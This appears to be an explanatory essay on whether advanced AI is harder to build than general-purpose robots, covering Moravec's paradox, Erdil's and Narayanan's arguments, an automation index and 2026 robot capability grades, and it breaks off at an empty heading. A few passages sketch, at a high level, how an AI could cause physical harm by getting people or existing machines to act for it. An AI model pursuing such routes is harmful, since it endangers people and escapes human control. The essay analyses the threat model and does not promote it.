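# Is advanced AI harder to build than capable robots, and what does the answer change about AI risk?

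## What is being compared, and why the order matters

Artificial intelligence and robotics have advanced at different speeds. Software now does much of people's desk work, but robots still struggle with most manual work. The order in which the two technologies mature affects how AI could cause serious harm. Without capable machines, an AI system depends on people for almost anything physical, and it depends on them less as robots improve.

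On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood unproved since 1859. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The non-profit that develops Lean checked and confirmed the proof a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

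Nobody can yet rely on a robot to clean an unfamiliar kitchen. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that no robot had cleaned a full kitchen from start to finish. In September, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presented a humanoid, guided by OpenAI's Astra model, that gathered up coffee bags and threw out old cartons in a kitchen new to it. Tidying is only part of the job, and a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot would succeed. Some San Francisco households can already hire a cleaning robot from the startup Tau Robotics, but human technicians supervise it remotely and direct much of what it does, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

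Whether the contrast shows that robots are harder to build than advanced AI depends on what counts as advanced AI, what counts as a capable robot, and above all what "harder" means.

### Minds, machines and the line between them

Cognitive capability is the ability to do work that a person could do remotely through a computer. It includes proving theorems, writing software, designing a factory, and running a company by email and video call. Sorting work by where a person could do it is different from sorting it by bodily skill. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that teachers and pharmacists generally work in person although their jobs demand no complex perception or movement, whereas plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons need dexterous hands. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that adult reasoning tests were easier for machines than a small child's perception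 and movement.) A pharmacy might therefore keep its human staff for legal or social reasons long after machines could do the work, so one could infer little about the state of robotics from their presence.

A general-purpose robot is a robot, of any shape, that can do most manual tasks in places that nobody has specially prepared for it. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* notes that such machines are usually but not always humanoid. Its opening example, a robot called Reflex, has pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. A welding arm in a car factory is not general-purpose, because it welds the same joint thousands of times in a space that engineers laid out around it. Boston Dynamics' Stretch does useful commercial work unloading heavy boxes from containers, but it handles only boxes, and an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Even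 a robot that could fold any garment in any bedroom would not meet the definition, because folding is only one task.

The kitchen in the example is "unfamiliar" because of the condition about unprepared places. Roboticists call it transfer, or generalization, when a robot succeeds with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's account of its own robot model, calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. A robot that has practised in one kitchen for a month may fail in the one next door, where the drawers open differently and the pans are somewhere else.

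Robots move using actuators, which turn a signal into motion, such as the electric motor in an elbow joint. Dexterity is skilled handling of objects, including control of grip and force. A robot with excellent actuators can still lack it. For example, a fast, strong arm may crush a bag of crisps if nothing measures how hard the fingers are pressing or if the software reacts too late. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it tries to grasp a glass.

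Teleoperation is remote control of a machine by a person or an AI. Tau's technicians wear virtual-reality goggles that show them the view from the robot's cameras. When the robot makes beds or folds laundry, it copies a human pilot's motions, which sensors transmit to it, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). A neatly made bed is therefore good evidence of what the robot's body can do, but no evidence that the robot could have made the bed alone. For this reason, Rivière and Denain assess only systems that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes the large majority of industrial robots in use, because they follow fixed scripts or a person's commands.

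Teleoperation also makes the two technologies harder to separate. The pilot works remotely, through a computer, so on a literal reading, piloting a robot is cognitive work. An AI that could do *all* remote work could then control any existing robot about as well as a human pilot can, and the robot's remaining limits would come from its hands, motors, sensors and batteries. People who find this reading natural will tend to see robotics as a hardware problem plus a temporary software problem, unlike those who think of fine motor control as a separate skill that an AI could lack while excelling at everything else on a screen.

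### Four meanings of "harder"

In the plainest sense, one ability is harder than another if it needs more computation, either to train a model or to run it. Robots often have to do the second kind of computation under a deadline. A robot has a fraction of a second to respond when a wet plate slips through its fingers, while a mathematician can wait an hour for a data centre to return a proof.

A second possibility is that training data are scarcer for robots. People had already written down an enormous amount of text, code and mathematics before anyone trained a model on it. Nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands feel and do while they scrub a pan, so companies have begun to make one. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors during their working day. Erdil attributes differences in performance between systems to compute, data and algorithms together, and a better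 algorithm can reach the same performance with less of the other two. Better algorithms can therefore ease a shortage of data even if nobody collects more.

"Harder" can also refer to dates, usually meaning that the first success came later. Those dates are seldom easy to settle because people disagree about what counts as success. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the robot company Sunday, proposes that any claim of success should state how well the robot performs, over what range of homes and objects, and how much extra data or adjustment each new home requires. Without those details, the headline "robot folds laundry" may describe a robot that folds one shirt on one prepared table or, years later, a robot that folds any shirt in any bedroom.

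Finally, there is the wait between first success and wide use. According to Hindustan Times, making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a greasy kitchen makes that repeated work harder still. Sunday compares this wait to the one in aviation. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds in 1903, and the first scheduled airline service, a single route across Tampa Bay, began eleven years later. Rivière and Denain use a finer scale, from early research through "significant limits in lab" and "validated in lab" to pilot and then production deployment. A task can stay at any of those stages for a long time. Even a reliable robot takes time to spread, because somebody has to build, deliver and repair each additional one, whereas the owner of a model that has learned a desk job can run more copies on whatever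 computers are available.

Whether a driverless car is harder to build than an AI that converses fluently can depend heavily on which of these measures is used. Driving seems to need less computation, at least after training, because the software has to fit on a computer inside the car, while the strongest language models run in data centres. The comparison on data is mixed. Any car with cameras and a human driver can supply plentiful examples of ordinary driving, but the strange situations that matter most for safety are rare. Waymo and Wayve, two driverless-car companies, therefore train their systems partly with world models, which generate interactive video of scenes that a car might meet.

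The claim that "self-driving turned out to be harder than language" is ambiguous, because difficulty can be measured by the date of first success or by the wait until wide use. Experimental cars steered themselves along motorways in the mid-1990s, long before any program could hold a fluent conversation, so driving was easier by the first measure. Driving was much harder by the second measure, because fluent chatbots spread around the world within months of their release, while driverless cars, some thirty years after those motorway trials, still work within geographical limits and sometimes under human monitoring, even as their numbers grow.

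A car does not need the dexterity to handle objects, so its history cannot settle how long robots will take to work in kitchens. The example does show that evidence of difficulty in one sense is weak evidence of difficulty in another. Which sense matters for AI risk depends on the danger. A danger that requires millions of robots depends on wide use, but one that requires a few dozen in a single building could arrive soon after the first robots work reliably.

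### The robotics lag

The robotics lag is the number of years between AI that can do all remote work and robots that can do most physical work. Write C for the year in which AI first reaches the cognitive mark and R for the year in which robots first reach the physical one, and the lag is

lag = R − C.

It is a difference between two dates of capability. The time needed to build robots in large numbers comes on top of it.

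The lag starts only when AI can do all remote work, which it cannot yet do, so the lag is different from today's gap between software and robots. Suppose, for illustration, that robots will be able to do most physical work in 2045. If AI masters all remote work in 2030, the lag is fifteen years. If AI takes until 2043, the lag is two years, even though robotics progresses at the same pace in both cases and robots trail software throughout. A person can therefore expect a short lag without being optimistic about robots, if they expect AI to take a long time to master the last remote tasks.

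The four cases below have rough boundaries, and their consequences for risk differ more than their lengths might suggest.

- A long lag lasts a decade or more. AI can do everything that people do through a computer, yet people still repair power lines, unload ships and work at laboratory benches. An AI system that needs something physical done has to work through them or through the specialised machines that already exist.
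- A short lag lasts a few years. The same dependence on people exists but ends quickly, perhaps before governments and companies have adjusted to the cognitive change.
- With a lag near zero, the two abilities arrive within about a year of each other, and there is hardly any period in which AI can plan everything and handle little.
- A negative lag means that robots come first. General-purpose machines are already at work in homes and factories when AI finally masters the rest of remote work, so the most capable systems arrive in a world with mechanical hands to spare.

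The definition requires AI to do *all* remote work but robots to do only *most* physical work. A few desk tasks that are hard to automate could therefore push C back by years and shrink the lag, even if robots progressed no differently. "Most" may also be too low a bar for some purposes. Robots that can do most physical work would transform the labour market, but if they had to keep a power station running with no people left to help, it might stop because of the tasks they could not do.

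R also probably depends on C. Designing motors, writing control software and planning factories are largely remote work, so an AI that can do all remote work can do much of a robotics company's work. Subtracting one forecast from the other is misleading if the robot forecaster assumed that humans would do the engineering.

### Needing a body to think, and needing robots to do harm

Two claims about AI and bodies often appear together in arguments about risk. The first is that a mind needs a body to become intelligent, because understanding grows out of years of moving, touching and bumping into things. The second is that an AI needs robots to do great harm, because software on a server cannot lift or break anything. Either claim can lead people to think that AI poses little danger while robots are clumsy. But needing robots for intelligence is different from needing them for harm, so either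 claim could be true without the other.

The claim about intelligence is about learning, so the relevant evidence is whether systems trained without bodies keep failing at tasks where bodily experience should help. The claim about harm is about means of action, so testing it requires tracing the ways an AI's decision could lead to physical damage and checking which of them could work through people, computer networks or existing machines, without new robots.

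If intelligence requires a body, developers could still copy a system's software to a data centre once it had learned what it needed from a robot, and it might do harm there with no robot attached. If text and video are enough to produce a brilliant mind but great harm requires physical action, that mind would be dangerous only to the extent that it could get others to act for it. Sunday's description of home robotics as a practical test of general intelligence is compatible with either case, since a test of an ability doesn't have to be the only way to acquire it.

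The two claims also have different consequences for the lag. If intelligence needs a fairly capable body, advanced AI almost certainly cannot arrive long before capable robots. If great harm needs robots, a long lag remains possible and would be reassuring, because very capable AI would exist for years without the means to cause such harm. Someone who holds both claims therefore cannot count on those years for safety, because the claim about intelligence makes a long lag very unlikely.

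## Why reasoning was automated before movement

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely, as Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991).

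Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known statement of this disparity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring computers up to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was comparing two particular groups of skills. People now often use the name "Moravec's paradox" for a much broader claim that is much easier to dispute, namely that whatever is hard for humans is easy for machines and vice versa.

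Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain, he argued, encode a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top, and it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. In his view it is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems so when humans do it. Matching people at algebra is therefore easier for a machine than matching them at catching a ball, which people do superbly.

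### What Moravec expected from faster computers

Moravec thought the main obstacle was computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that the computers of the time were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for seeing, hearing and the other things people do most naturally. By 1991, he judged an ordinary computer to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

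Moravec based these figures on the retina, whose nerve cells do a job that engineers had also programmed computers to do. In the version he published in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

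He expected movement to be automated eventually too. In the 1998 paper, he pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computers to a flood that would cover the peaks too within about half a century. His 1991 timetable put simple household and factory robots in the 2000s, robots that learn in the 2010s, and robots that rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s. Engineers would combine these robots with reasoning programs only in the 2030s, producing machines with most human abilities.

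Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note that appears to be McCarthy's, warns that the ideas of the time might not achieve human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

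The hardware forecast has held up well. Moravec told an interviewer this year that his 1988 prediction was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). He was less accurate about the order of events. He had classed common sense as hard to automate, along with sight and hearing. His example in 1991 was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Language models learned that sort of knowledge from text, without robots having to come first, and fluent conversation arrived well before skilled robot hands. He had expected programmers to write advanced AI as separate modules and had not foreseen networks that develop their abilities from data, according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026). Computing power was necessary, as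 he said, but which abilities were automated next also depended on what data was available to learn from.

### Erdil's version

In December 2024 Erdil revised the evolutionary explanation to include data as a factor. He thought Moravec's account captured something important but was incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can.

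He starts from the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one holds a byte, the brain stores about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to roughly 750 megabytes (Erdil's figure is 400). With either figure, the connections hold more than a hundred thousand times as much information as the genome, so the genome cannot specify each connection. Moravec noticed this in 1998 and pointed out that insects differ, because a few hundred million bits of genome are enough to specify the wiring of an insect's hundred thousand neurons.

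Human genes can still set the brain's general layout, the rules by which experience changes its connections, and some basic instincts. Erdil therefore likens evolution to the engineers who design a neural network and its training method, and a person's early life to the training run. Moravec's picture then needs some revision, because a billion years of experience can only have shaped how quickly and how well the brain acquires skills, not stored finished skills in the newborn brain.

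The training run also has a size, which Erdil estimates from the synapses. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he counts each firing as about one arithmetic operation:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, so the total covers roughly the first thirty years of a life. The leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded that amount of computation, and they had seen far more data than any person. Erdil reasons that they would have been superhuman if they had also learned as efficiently as the brain. They were not, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. The brain's algorithms can't be better for all tasks, because many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds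 and then answer complex questions about them.

Erdil infers which skills evolution tuned thoroughly from how slowly natural selection works. Even antibiotic resistance, which is very valuable to bacteria in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to spread through most of a population. Selection will therefore have tuned a skill thoroughly only if the skill is old and small improvements in it left an animal with more descendants. Sight and control of the limbs meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little while the rest of its species is bad at it. The kind of general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new. Erdil therefore predicts that AI will do best, and soonest, at tasks that evolution tuned weakly and for which developers can gather much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

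A brain that learns well from little experience should learn algebra well too, so the argument requires that evolution tuned us specifically for perception and movement. Some of this tuning is plainly specific, as with the eyes and ears, which Erdil counts as supporting hardware. But the genome calculation doesn't show how much of the brain's learning method is specialised in this way. Erdil also concedes that extra time helps evolution only if a better design exists to find. He thinks one did partly because AI performs poorly on these tasks, which is what he is trying to explain.

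### Why a hard skill can look easy

Erdil argues that people underrate the difficulty of movement because they judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above ordinary ones. Where natural selection has been strongest, almost everybody is close to the same high standard, so people don't notice the skill involved. Genetic luck could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another, but it does not give anyone a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's.

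Suppose an ordinary adult can pick up an egg without breaking it 999 times out of 1,000, and the most careful person alive can do it all 1,000 times. People wouldn't call this a talent. In chess, the best player would beat an ordinary one in essentially every game. These comparisons rank people against one another, but they don't measure how much computation it takes to pick up an egg or play chess.

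Erdil proposes using the spread to forecast automation. The wider the gap between the median performer and the best among people with equal training, the earlier one should expect a task to be automated. He offers this as one signal among many, and it is sometimes wrong. Noughts and crosses is trivial to program, yet its spread is close to zero because the game is so simple that nearly all adults can play it perfectly. Manual skills can also have a wide spread. Violinists with the same years of practice surely differ a great deal, so by this measure one would expect a robot violinist fairly early.

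### Erdil's list after two years

Erdil expected AI to take over four kinds of work early, at least in part: the abstract side of mathematics and science, including AI research; software engineering; art that needs no skilled movement, such as novels, music and digital pictures; and the parts of senior management that a person can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

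Mathematics is his clearest success. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years after he wrote. He had named a shortage of good data as the only obstacle, and thought paid experts and machine-generated examples would overcome it. Lean helps with this because no human has to check the attempted proofs. AI research is also becoming more automated. As evidence, jefftk (2026), in the November blog post *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, links to assessments by the evaluator METR and by OpenAI and Anthropic. One question in the writer Gwern Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, prepared in April 2026, assumes that language models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent.

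The forecasts for art and management are harder to judge. Software can now produce songs and pictures in any quantity, but Erdil excluded art for which buyers want a human artist, and nobody has specified which art that is. He also expected executives to keep their jobs for social and legal reasons while AI made them more productive, so the fact that people still hold these jobs in 2026 is not evidence against his forecast.

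Plumbers, mechanics and surgeons still work with their own hands. Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but surgeons control them. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots are not close to matching human dexterity.

The list looks good, but it was an easy test of the evolutionary explanation. By the end of 2024, language models already wrote usable code and robots were still clumsy, so anyone could have produced much the same list by extending those trends, without considering evolution. Skills that evolved long ago but are easy to engineer, or that evolved recently but are hard to engineer, are a better test.

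Walking is an awkward case for Erdil's view that older skills are harder to automate. Animals walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had a hand that could use a screwdriver, so walking should have been harder to automate than using hands. But Goldberg says robots are very good at locomotion and acrobatics, and can run a half marathon faster than a human, while their hands lag. A defender of Erdil could reply that a road race is far simpler than crossing a cluttered bedroom, or that fine control of the hand depends on much older biological systems. Driverless taxis are also an awkward case, because driving makes heavy demands on perception and so should have been among the later jobs to be automated. But driving needs no dexterity, and data on ordinary driving are plentiful. In both cases, the simplicity of the physical output seems to matter more than the age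 of the skill.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has checked whether the paradox is true. He complains that AI researchers repeat it as fact, and they still do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for instance, presents it as settled knowledge, along with the evolutionary explanation for it.

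A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Narayanan's examples fill four boxes:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Searching the web |
| Hard for AI | Playing football | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

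Researchers, he says, talk about only two of the four boxes. Football interests them because people show that it is possible, and web search because it is so useful. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines are too dull to mention. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both because there is so little prospect of progress.

If each box held 100 tasks, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. Of the 200 tasks that are easy for people, half would be easy for AI and half would be hard. If we then left out the top-left and bottom-right boxes, every remaining task would be easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, so the choice of examples alone would have created a perfect inverse relationship.

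Moravec's own history lends this some support. He wrote in 1998 that most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on computers that managed about a million instructions per second. Chess was the visible exception, because its prestige attracted the largest machines and corporate sponsors. By his estimate, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second when it played chess. That was some 6,000 times the roughly 500 million available to robotics programs in 1998. Although chess may well need less computation than walking across a room, chess programs also had far more of it available.

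The objection therefore succeeds against the broad slogan. *CogToM* (2026), which tests how well language models reason about other people's minds, offers a small check within one field. It compared the models' average accuracy on each kind of task with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The two figures were close for most tasks, so the models tended to do well where the experts agreed and badly where they did not. In one group of exceptions, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models scored between 30% and 80%, and the models did worst on perception tasks. Agreement between experts is only a rough stand-in for ease, and a test for language models cannot measure balance or grip. Still, a positive relationship with some striking exceptions is far from a general inversion of what humans and machines find easy.

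Moravec's narrower claim is less exposed to this criticism. The relevant sample for judging whether AI or robots come first is the work that employers pay for. That work doesn't include noughts and crosses or reading undecipherable scripts, so leaving them out doesn't distort a comparison between accountants and plumbers. Tasks can also move between boxes. Two years ago the Riemann hypothesis belonged at the bottom right, hard for everyone, and it has since moved up.

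### Turning the paradox into a score for each job

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied the theory to close to a full sample of paid work. He had three AI models rate more than 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, on four proxies. These were performance variance (Erdil's spread between people), data abundance (the amount of digital training material), tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but have not written down), and the algorithmic gap (the brain's advantage, or lack of one, in learning the task).

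Each rating runs from 0 to 2, with higher numbers meant to indicate easier automation. Schaal averages each task's four ratings with equal weights, then averages across the occupation's tasks, counting core tasks twice. For example, an imaginary job might have a core task that scores 2, 2, 1 and 2 and a minor task that scores 0.5 on all four. The core task averages 1.75, so the job's exposure is (2 × 1.75 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.33.

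Management, science and engineering were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters near the bottom. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an influential earlier index, in which GPT-4 and human raters judged how much time a language model could save. They correlate negatively with three indices that predate large language models, so earlier economists had expected AI to affect rather different jobs.

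Schaal reads the results as consistent with Moravec's paradox and its evolutionary explanation, but the method could hardly have produced different ones. An AI model estimated the spread in performance among equally trained riggers without any measurements. Its instructions were built on Erdil's theory, and its training data presumably included many statements that desk work is easy for AI and manual work is hard. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in the instructions, such as debugging software for a task with abundant data, may have anchored the answers. No human rated the same tasks on the four proxies as a check. The weakest of the three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians appear among the five most exposed occupations.

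Another problem is that the tacit-knowledge proxy moves in the opposite direction from the other three, so weighting all four equally partly cancels out what the others measure. Schaal also describes its relationship with wages as positive in some passages and negative in another, perhaps because a high score means *little* tacit knowledge. The index is useful as a consistent statement of what the theory implies for about 900 occupations. Testing the theory would require measuring real workers' performance and comparing it with the dates when machines learned to do each task.

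### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan's other main objection is that reasoning was never easy for AI. In *Mind Children*, Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that solved puzzles like stacking blocks in a given order. Such programs worked only in closed worlds with fully specified rules. Narayanan points out that reasoning in the open world needs common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are hard for AI. He doubts that "abstract reasoning" exists as a separate skill, and he calls AI reasoning that could replace human experts in fields such as law or scientific research "still very much unsolved".

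That last claim is too strong for late 2026. Scientific research is one of his two examples, and AI now does a growing share of it, including some of the hardest mathematics ever attempted. Mathematics has fixed rules, but listing the permitted moves, as a chess program does, doesn't lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts still direct and check much of the work, however, and AI is doing part of scientists' jobs rather than replacing them.

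Narayanan's account of why reasoning might be limited has aged better. AI became superb at chess, he suggests, because every game provides immediate and accurate feedback. There is no comparable way to grade a million legal arguments, and reasoning in medicine is also limited by what anyone yet knows. This explanation doesn't depend on biology, and it fits the record about as well as Erdil's. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check proofs and run tests. The two accounts disagree about law and corporate strategy, which are recent skills in evolutionary terms but slow and expensive to check. Erdil's reasoning implies that these would be automated early, at least once the data improve, while Narayanan's implies that they would be automated late.

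Feedback also affects progress in robotics. A program can try a proof a million times overnight, whereas a robot practising with real plates needs time for each attempt and someone to clear away what it breaks. On this view, movement was automated second at least partly because physical failures are slow and expensive, regardless of how long ago animals learned to grasp.

### The precedent of computer vision

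Sight is the best available test of whether an old skill must stay hard to automate, because it is among the oldest and most vital skills and was half of Moravec's original claim. In his 1998 paper, he expected machines to acquire it step by step as computers improved. A million instructions per second were enough to track a white line and 100 million were enough to follow a road, and he expected 10 billion to be enough to find objects in clutter.

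Performance on tasks such as object recognition rose abruptly around 2012 and 2013, Narayanan writes, because of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but they lacked the computing power. Nobody thought of using graphics chips to supply it until shortly before the breakthrough. Moravec had not foreseen this. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then stall on real problems.

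The episode supports his view that machine perception needed faster hardware. It also counts against using a skill's evolutionary age to predict *when* it will be automated. Someone who argued in 2010 that machines would need decades more to recognise a cat, because eyes had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve, would have been proved wrong almost immediately. Narayanan thinks people who expect robotics to improve slowly are falsely reassured in the same way, since a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

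Robotics may be less open to a sudden advance than vision was. When deep learning arrived, the internet already held huge numbers of photographs, and cameras were cheap and good. Recordings of handwork are scarce by comparison, and a robot with a better algorithm would still need a hand that can feel what it holds. Even a breakthrough would take time to spread. Narayanan notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power. A sudden advance like the one in vision could therefore shorten the robotics lag by many years and still leave most kitchens without a robot for some time afterwards.

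## What robots can do in 2026, compared with software agents

How far robots trail software agents depends on the task. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded the best available robots of any shape on fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They considered how often the robots succeeded, how fast they were compared with a person, and how well their skills transferred. The grades range from early research, where robots have shown only fragments of the task, to production deployment, where they do it commercially and meet the field's safety and quality standards.

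| Task | Grade | Reliability | Speed | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Full task unattempted; 100% with four rigid plugs in the open | 27 seconds per plug | Unknown |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | Unknown | None |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | About 52% across one company's tasks; 83% for threading shoelaces | 3–5 times slower than a person | None |
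| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Over 95% | 4 times slower | None |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in a stable setting |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills water; no success rate | Up to 2 times slower | None |
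| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | 40% slower for the best dishwasher loading; other robots at least 4 times slower | Some, for wiping and putting away |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Parts only, with remote human help | 10 times slower | None |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for jeans | 5 times slower for towels, 10 or more for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
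| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies speed up the videos as much as tenfold | New homes and objects |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Probably high; no direct measurements | Up to about 4 km/h | Largely untested |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | 7–15 km/h on the ground | Small zones only |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots | Works in uncontrolled waters |

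All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot, but only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects had. Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because there were enough demonstrations to judge them, so the list leaves out jobs that robot companies have barely tried, such as rewiring an old house. As a result, it probably makes robots look more capable of manual work in general than they are.

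### From warehouse shelves to flat-pack furniture

Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm, takes goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It can handle a hardback book or a bag of sweets, works at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain said warehouse deployments of this kind are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The objects vary widely, but little else does. Vulcan barely moves, no people enter its zone, and Amazon can arrange the shelves to suit it.

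Laundry is harder because cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it, and here too variety adds to the difficulty. Physical Intelligence's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans, and an inside-out T-shirt takes them about twenty times as long as it takes a person. A robot from a rival company, DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's robot then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Folding is nearly as reliable as warehouse picking when the items are uniform, but less reliable with the mix of clothes in a family's washing basket.

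Robots can learn a narrow skill quickly, such as using a key. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that Physical Intelligence had completed eleven of them in about three months, including opening a lock with a key. He had assumed that keys would require a sense of touch, but the robot used only cameras. He warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Hardly anyone needs a robot that can open only one door, although an arm that can pick only warehouse goods is useful all day.

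Furniture assembly adds a long chain of different steps. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley holds planks in position while a person drives all the screws. The robot works with one kind of plank, and the last plank has special handles for it to grip. Robots are similarly limited at cooking. They have fried meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but people peel and chop the ingredients for the most capable system, and no general robot had made pasta or a salad by February. Timing makes cooking harder, because a robot can't undo mistakes such as burning garlic.

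Small error rates compound over a long job. Suppose that assembling a shelf takes fifty steps, and that a robot gets each one right 99% of the time but can't correct its mistakes. It would finish the shelf about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it would finish about 8% of the time. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again would finish much more often.

### Why a robot can cross Mars but struggle with a lift button

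Robots can recover from mistakes more easily when navigating than when handling objects. A delivery robot that drifts off course can correct its path when the next camera image arrives, but a robot hand that misses a glass may knock it over and create a harder problem. Rivière and Denain add that a navigating robot has no contact forces to manage as long as it avoids collisions, and that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably to the real world.

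Harsh surroundings therefore matter less than one might expect. Thousands of driverless haulage trucks work in remote mines. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, and had to fly itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. (Batteries are a more ordinary limit: the best four-legged robots last about two hours.)

A single task, such as taking a lift, can involve both moving and handling. Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport near Tokyo carry passengers between floors, but they never need to press a button because they have an electronic link to the lifts. Robots that operate lifts with their own arms take at least five times as long as a person.

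### What has changed since February

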